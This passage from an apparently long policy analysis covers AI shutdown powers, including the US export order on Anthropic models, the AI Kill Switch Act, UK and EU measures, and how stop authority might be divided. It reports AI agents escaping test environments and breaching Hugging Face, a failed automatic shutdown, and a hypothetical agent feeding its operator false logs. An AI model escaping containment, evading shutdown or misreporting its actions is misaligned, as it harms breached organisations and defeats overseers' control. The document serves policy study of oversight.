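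Anthropic has an obvious interest in these results. If they are right, the order removed little of the risk described in the Amazon report, because an attacker could have used a weaker model that was still on sale. The government's best argument is that if one safeguard failed, others may fail too. Officials could not have tested that in an afternoon, and Mythos-level hacking ability would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

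Existing hostility between the government and Anthropic made the export order harder to trust. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies.

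Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what would lead it to lift the order. Exchanges publish this kind of information about trading pauses in advance.

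### Is using a model an export?

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Kessler said these letters, unlike licence applications, did not need formal approval from other departments, and no interagency review took place.

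Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order was much wider than the second provision, since it also covered people such as a Canadian office worker.

A more basic question is whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such use is probably not a "release" of technology under the department's rules, which do not count potential access as a release. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January the House passed a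 bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought Commerce lacked this power.

The department could argue that access transfers technology because a foreign developer can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein proposes instead that an individual answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyber weapon. That theory would support blocking dangerous answers better than it would support banning all foreign use.

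No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could therefore send another letter on the same legal theory. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

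### How access returned

On 26 June a second letter allowed a selected group to use Mythos 5 again. The group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction. For two weeks, the order had kept them from using the models whose safeguards the company was trying to improve.

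During that time Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. S&P Global describes this as a partial reversal, possibly because Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its other partners on 30 June.

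Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to new models so officials could test them first. A presidential order of 2 June had already called for a voluntary scheme like this, with access up to 30 days before release. Companies may find it harder to decline after seeing the government switch off a competitor's model.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 23 July. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers. The details below come from the sponsor's print of 13 July.

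The bill covers AI systems developed using computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour per AI chip, that would rent 20,000 chips for 104 days. The bill applies only if the company also offers the technology to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

These tests exclude universities and small firms, but also any developer in its first year of sales, however capable its model. A compute provider that only rents out machines would probably not be covered either. The department would update the definitions every year, so it could lower the $100 million threshold if developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply.

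A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules. It would have to consider graduated measures, including slowing a model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. With that last measure, a hospital could keep its software running on last year's model while investigators examined the new one. The department could consider all these measures and still leave them out of the rules.

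The bill does not require companies to practise a shutdown. It also excuses a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore avoid a penalty by repairing the switch afterwards. Regular drills, like those that stock exchanges hold, would be a better safeguard.

### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify the company's compliance and report to Congress.

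| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | The company's last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Five days after the company's request | The Secretary must decide, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The company's last chance to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. for review |

It makes sense to keep an order in force while the company challenges it, because the break-in at Hugging Face took about two days and a stop that waited for an appeal could come too late. But a company that used its full 48 hours might wait a week for the Secretary's answer, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. The order also has no end date, though Congress could make it expire after, say, seven days unless the Secretary gave written reasons for renewing it.

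A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The higher penalty would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year, but about 15 per cent of the daily revenue of one that earned $50 billion. A very large company might prefer to pay for a while rather than comply, so the department's ability to have the Attorney General seek a court order could matter more than the penalty.

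At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump said before the election that he would veto their legislation. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill from the Republican John Kennedy, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

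Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has argued that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this view, because OpenAI's main delay was in recognising the danger. But OpenAI also spent nine days searching for the last version of the research model's family, which shows that even a developer can struggle to shut everything down.

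### Acting before anyone is harmed

The power to issue an order begins only after an incident has occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require no harm, so an order can be issued before any harm occurs.

| Covered incident | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
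| Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism | No |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No |

If a model hid a dangerous capability from its monitors, the department could order a shutdown the same day, before anyone was hurt.

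The gap is widest when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Suppose researchers discover a jailbreak that would help any user attack a power grid, but nobody has used it yet. The model has not hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, so there has probably been no covered incident. The bill's graduated measures are meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the department could not order a company to use them at that stage.

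For the same reason, the bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic. It also would not stop Commerce from sending another export control letter, so the government could still use its less clearly defined export control power whenever the bill's power did not apply.

One advantage of waiting for an incident is that a court can check whether something happened more easily than it can check a prediction. If Congress wanted to allow earlier orders, it could require evidence from independent tests. Shortly before the June order, according to Rozenshtein, Amodei had proposed basing such decisions on third-party assessments.

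### The exclusion for testing

A covered incident must also take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Testers often try to make a model hide its abilities or resist a shutdown. Without this exclusion, companies might have to report each success as an incident, which would give them a reason to test less.

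But the Hugging Face breach began in what OpenAI called "an internal evaluation", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers systems offered to other people, whereas OpenAI had not released the research model. The print containing the exclusion was dated three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The sponsors kept the exclusion when they introduced the bill ten days later.

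The department could still argue that the breach counted. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left their test environment by 8 July. OpenAI could answer that the activity was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could avoid this dispute during a breach by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches computers outside the test, and by covering unreleased models.

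Even then, an order might have come too late. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 19 and 20 July, so it could have waited until early August to report it. By then it had shut down the research model and its relatives. The power to order a stop would have been more useful if OpenAI had refused to shut them down.

### Britain's proposed power over data centres

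*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let a UK government minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put it forward with 11 other MPs from several parties.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had a security or operational failure, that an AI system had helped to cause it, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe harm to human life. The harm would only have to be reasonably likely, so the minister could act while a cyberattack was spreading, before it had cut off anyone's electricity.

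The amendment goes further than the US bill on preparation. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If the government itself closed premises or turned off machines, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

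Closing a data centre also stops its other customers' work, so an order against a single AI system would usually be better. But the amendment covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that a company was testing internally would probably not qualify, even if it escaped. A British minister also could not switch off a model serving UK users from a data centre abroad.

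The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers of this kind, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the government's own amendment of 19 October as a way to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. More detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry. This amendment could help the government prepare for the next incident, but it would not give the government power to stop a system during one.

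### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to act on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. It can therefore act before an incident. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers suitable commitments, it can make them binding and close the matter.

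Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily penalty under the US bill. The provider can challenge the Commission's binding decisions in the EU courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend them.

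Evaluation and dialogue suit a dispute about whether a model is safe enough to sell, but they are too slow for an agent that is already breaking into computers. The AI Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so Article 93 would have been a doubtful basis for stopping OpenAI's research model.

| | US export directive | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | Article 93 |
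|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The government's judgement of a national security risk | A covered incident has occurred | An AI-related network failure that poses a catastrophic risk | Action is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce risk needs a prior evaluation |
| **Target** | Foreign access to two models | Companies above the computing and revenue thresholds | Data centres and the AI systems in them | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
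| **Speed** | About 90 minutes | No fixed deadline for stopping; confirmation as soon as practicable | No fixed deadline | Probably weeks or longer if evaluation and dialogue come first |
| **Appeal** | A customer sued, then dropped the case | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | The High Court, if the government enforces a stop itself | The EU courts |
| **Legal status** | Lifted on 30 June 2026; no court ruling | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Proposed; not yet considered on 3 June 2026 | In force since August 2026 |

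The export directive took effect fastest, but it rested on the least certain legal authority and gave the company no published conditions for restoring access. It would not have stopped a test like OpenAI's, because US staff could have kept running the model. None of the four clearly covers an unreleased model that escapes from its developer's own test.

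## Dividing stop authority among AI developers, compute providers and governments

Developers, compute providers and governments can each stop some AI systems, but no rule settles who should act first or what happens if they disagree. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. A division of authority also has to cover how quickly each party can act, whom it must tell, who can overrule it and who is liable for mistakes.

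One party may decide on a stop while another carries it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner". In June, the Commerce Department made the decision, and Anthropic was the intervention owner.

### How the AI parties compare with the market ones

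| Market | AI | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealer | Developer | It can act first and knows its own systems best | US law requires a broker-dealer to block bad orders automatically; Congress has passed no equivalent for developers |
| Exchange | Compute provider | It can cut off a customer from outside | An exchange can measure a firm's position in dollars; a provider has no agreed measure of exposure and no duty to watch for one |
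| Clearing house | None | | The clearing house sees nearly all of a firm's trades; nobody outside a developer sees its activity across all providers |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Government order | It can stop activity that everyone else has let continue | The breaker trips automatically at a published level, usually for 15 minutes; officials decide on an order, which may have no end date |

The hardest difference to remove between stock markets and AI systems is that AI activity has no common measure. Every stock order has a price and a size, so an exchange can add up a firm's trades without knowing why it made them. A compute provider could count how many outside organisations a customer's machines contact in an hour, but that count could be a poor guide to harm, because an agent planning a holiday might visit hundreds of websites while one attacking a hospital might contact only the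 hospital.

Automatic stops work well where the measure is clear. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of refineries, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The closest equivalent in AI is a sealed test, which should have no connection to the internet. Any connection is a good reason to stop the test without waiting for a person, just as any large position in Knight's 33 Account was a sign of trouble.

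An automatic stop can still fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September 2026. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for two and a half more hours. A developer therefore needs a second way to stop a test and someone on duty who can use it.

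### One incident, minute by minute

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for programming and runs it at three compute providers. An agent working for an ordinary customer abandons its task and starts breaking into other organisations' computers, one every ten minutes. The developer takes the full time allowed by OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Its stop switch is as fast as the one in OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision.

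Suppose also that the AI Kill Switch Act is in force and covers the developer. The agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, so the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order. The times for the government's steps are assumed, although the 90 minutes to comply matches the time Anthropic said it had in June.

| Minute | What happens | Organisations breached if the agent is still running |
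|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's monitors detect suspicious activity | 0 |
| 30 | The monitoring system pages the developer's staff | 3 |
| 40 | A victim traces the attack to one provider's machines, and contacts the provider and the Department of Homeland Security | 4 |
| 55 | The provider finds that the developer rents the machines, and calls the developer | 5 |
| 60 | The developer's staff cannot rule out a real attack and decide to pause the agent | 6 |
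| 61 | The agent stops | 6 |
| 160 | The provider names its customer to the department after a formal legal request | 16 |
| 220 | The Secretary has consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and issues an order | 22 |
| 310 | The developer's time to comply runs out | 31 |

If the developer's procedure works, the order comes more than two and a half hours after the agent has stopped. An automatic pause at minute 30 would have reduced the number of victims from six to three.

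The government's power matters more if the developer's staff wrongly dismiss the alarm. The agent would then breach 31 organisations before the order took effect, compared with 144 in a full day.

Officials could act much sooner if the developer had to notify them when the monitoring system paged its staff. At minute 30 they would know whom to call, and at minute 90 they could issue the order. If the developer then used its 35-second switch, the attack would end with nine victims. The bill, however, would give the developer 15 days to report the incident. Faster reporting and a ready switch would spare 22 organisations in this example without giving the government wider powers.

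Two hours is an optimistic estimate for identifying the developer. In July, Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents more than a week after the break-in began.

### When a compute provider's stop helps

At minute 55 the provider knows that something is wrong, but not which of the developer's programs is causing it. If it suspends the whole account, it interrupts everyone else using those machines, and the developer's software may move the faulty agent to one of the other two providers. The provider would do better to call the developer, and suspend the machines only if the developer asks or nobody answers within, say, 15 minutes.

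The provider becomes more useful after the developer has stopped the agent. The agent may have left programs running on machines that it took over or rented in someone else's name, and the developer's switch cannot stop those programs. Once the developer has identified the machines, their providers can shut them down.

Sometimes only the data centre's operator can stop an AI system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and gives the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Until someone convinces the firm that something is wrong, only the data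 centre's operator can turn off the machines.

The firm would probably earn less than $500 million a year from the model, so the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it. The Act might cover the developer, but the developer could not carry out the order. Britain's proposed power over data centres would apply directly to the operator.

Cutting the electricity is a poor way to stop an AI system. Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a system's power quickly, although President Trump has said that people "always have something to stop them", according to Axios. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time.

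### Who should hold the switch

Developers have a strong claim to stop authority because they know their systems and can stop one session without disturbing the rest. In the hypothetical incident, nobody else could have acted within an hour. In June, the Commerce Department set a rule for who could use Anthropic's models, but the company could not apply it, so everyone lost access.

But knowing the system does not guarantee a good decision. OpenAI's staff saw the warning on 27 June and let the test continue. A developer that stops loses revenue or research time immediately, while much of the damage from carrying on may fall on others. It may also lose customers to a rival that continues.

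The main argument for giving governments the power to shut down AI systems draws on the Hugging Face breach, in which an AI model took tens of thousands of actions. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) uses the breach to argue for a kill switch before a disaster. When introducing the kill switch bill, Lieu said the federal government needed "clear authority and process" for shutdowns (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Lawmakers also cite the breach as evidence that safety cannot depend only on developers' voluntary commitments (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*).

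The stock market supports their point about incentives. Knight never connected its own $2 million limit to a block, and the exchanges' voluntary controls let firms set limits too high to be useful. OpenAI accepts that voluntary action is not enough for security, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, companies that host models, organisations that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. A government could adopt these security rules without taking a power to shut systems down.

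Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that a broad switch would be dangerous in anyone's hands. If hospitals and power companies depend on a model, a mistaken shutdown could cause the kind of disruption the switch was meant to prevent. An attacker who gained control of the switch could cause that disruption deliberately, and a government could use the switch against a company it disliked. The June order, which followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, shows that these worries are realistic.

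Officials may also come under pressure to stop too much. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach is pushing regulators towards the wrong fixes. In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

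These objections are most convincing against a power to close whole data centres or withdraw all of a company's models, and much weaker against a power to make a developer use a narrow stop it already has. Officials could still order broad stops without a new power, since Commerce improvised one from export rules. A law with a defined trigger, an end date and a quick appeal would be harder to abuse, provided it also stopped officials from using the export rules instead.

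### A workable division

The table below sets out one way to divide the authority. The time limits are suggestions, and no country has adopted the whole arrangement.

| | Developer | Compute provider | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it may stop alone** | Any session, account, capability or model it runs | Machines that an attacker has taken over or rented under a false name, and anything the customer asks it to stop | Nothing directly; it orders the developer to act, or the provider if the developer cannot or will not |
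| **Evidence** | An alarm that staff cannot rule out | An attack traced to particular machines, or a verified request | A written finding of serious harm, under way or likely, that technical experts outside the company support |
| **Time to act** | At once in a sealed test; otherwise 30 minutes to decide and one minute to stop | 15 minutes | One hour to issue an order |
| **Whom it must tell** | The government when a serious alert goes out, and users when the stop affects them | The customer, before the stop if possible | The company, its users and the legislature |
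| **Who can overrule it** | The government can order a wider or longer stop | The government can order the provider to stop or reconnect the machines | A court; the order also expires after seven days unless officials renew it with reasons |
| **Who pays for a mistake** | The developer | The customer, if it asked for the stop; otherwise the provider, up to a limit | The government, if it had no reasonable grounds |

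A broad stop should require stronger evidence than a narrow one because a mistake costs more. A stop is worth making when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the damage the stop would prevent, is greater than the cost of the stop. Suppose an attack would cause $200 million of damage. If suspending one customer's account would prevent it and costs $20,000, the suspension is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real is above one in 10,000. If the only way to prevent it is to withdraw the whole model, at a cost of $100 million, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

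This calculation assumes that either stop would end the attack. If the agent has already moved to other accounts, suspending one account achieves little and the developer may have to withdraw the model. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a stop should establish the source of the incident, the least disruptive way to end it, who controls that stop, and how to check that it worked. Officials who cannot identify the source are not ready to issue an order, but they can ask developers and providers to check their own systems.

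Restarting also needs rules. A second person at the developer should approve a restart, as at a trading firm. A government stop order should state from the outset what the company must do to have it lifted, which the June letter apparently did not. No outsider should be able to force a developer to restart a model that the developer still considers dangerous.

Several governments may want their own stop switch. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to help create one, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. If each government could stop a model only for users in its own territory, a state could protect its residents without cutting off everyone else. Stopping an agent that was attacking computers around the world would require a wider halt, which the developer's national government is best placed to order.

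### Paying for a mistaken stop

The U.S. Congress bill does not provide compensation for a mistaken order. If the department stopped all the models of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a week's wait for the Secretary to reconsider would put about $960 million of revenue at risk. An order against one model that brought in a tenth of the revenue would put about $96 million at risk. The company's customers could also lose money.

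Officials have less reason to keep a stop order narrow if the company always pays for the losses, but they may wait too long if the government pays for every stop that turns out to be unnecessary. A court could instead award compensation only if officials lacked reasonable grounds when they acted.

A developer should bear the cost of its own false alarms, since it can improve its monitors. But its contracts should protect it from large claims when it pauses a service because of a genuine alarm, because fear of those claims could delay the next stop. A compute provider that follows an agreed procedure when suspending a customer could owe at most the fees for the lost time. If it suspended the wrong customer without calling first, it would have to cover that customer's losses.

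Customers would also need to know whether a stop was justified. Under the bill, nonpublic information that companies give the department is exempt from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable while attackers could still exploit a weakness, but Congress could require a public summary once the company has fixed it.
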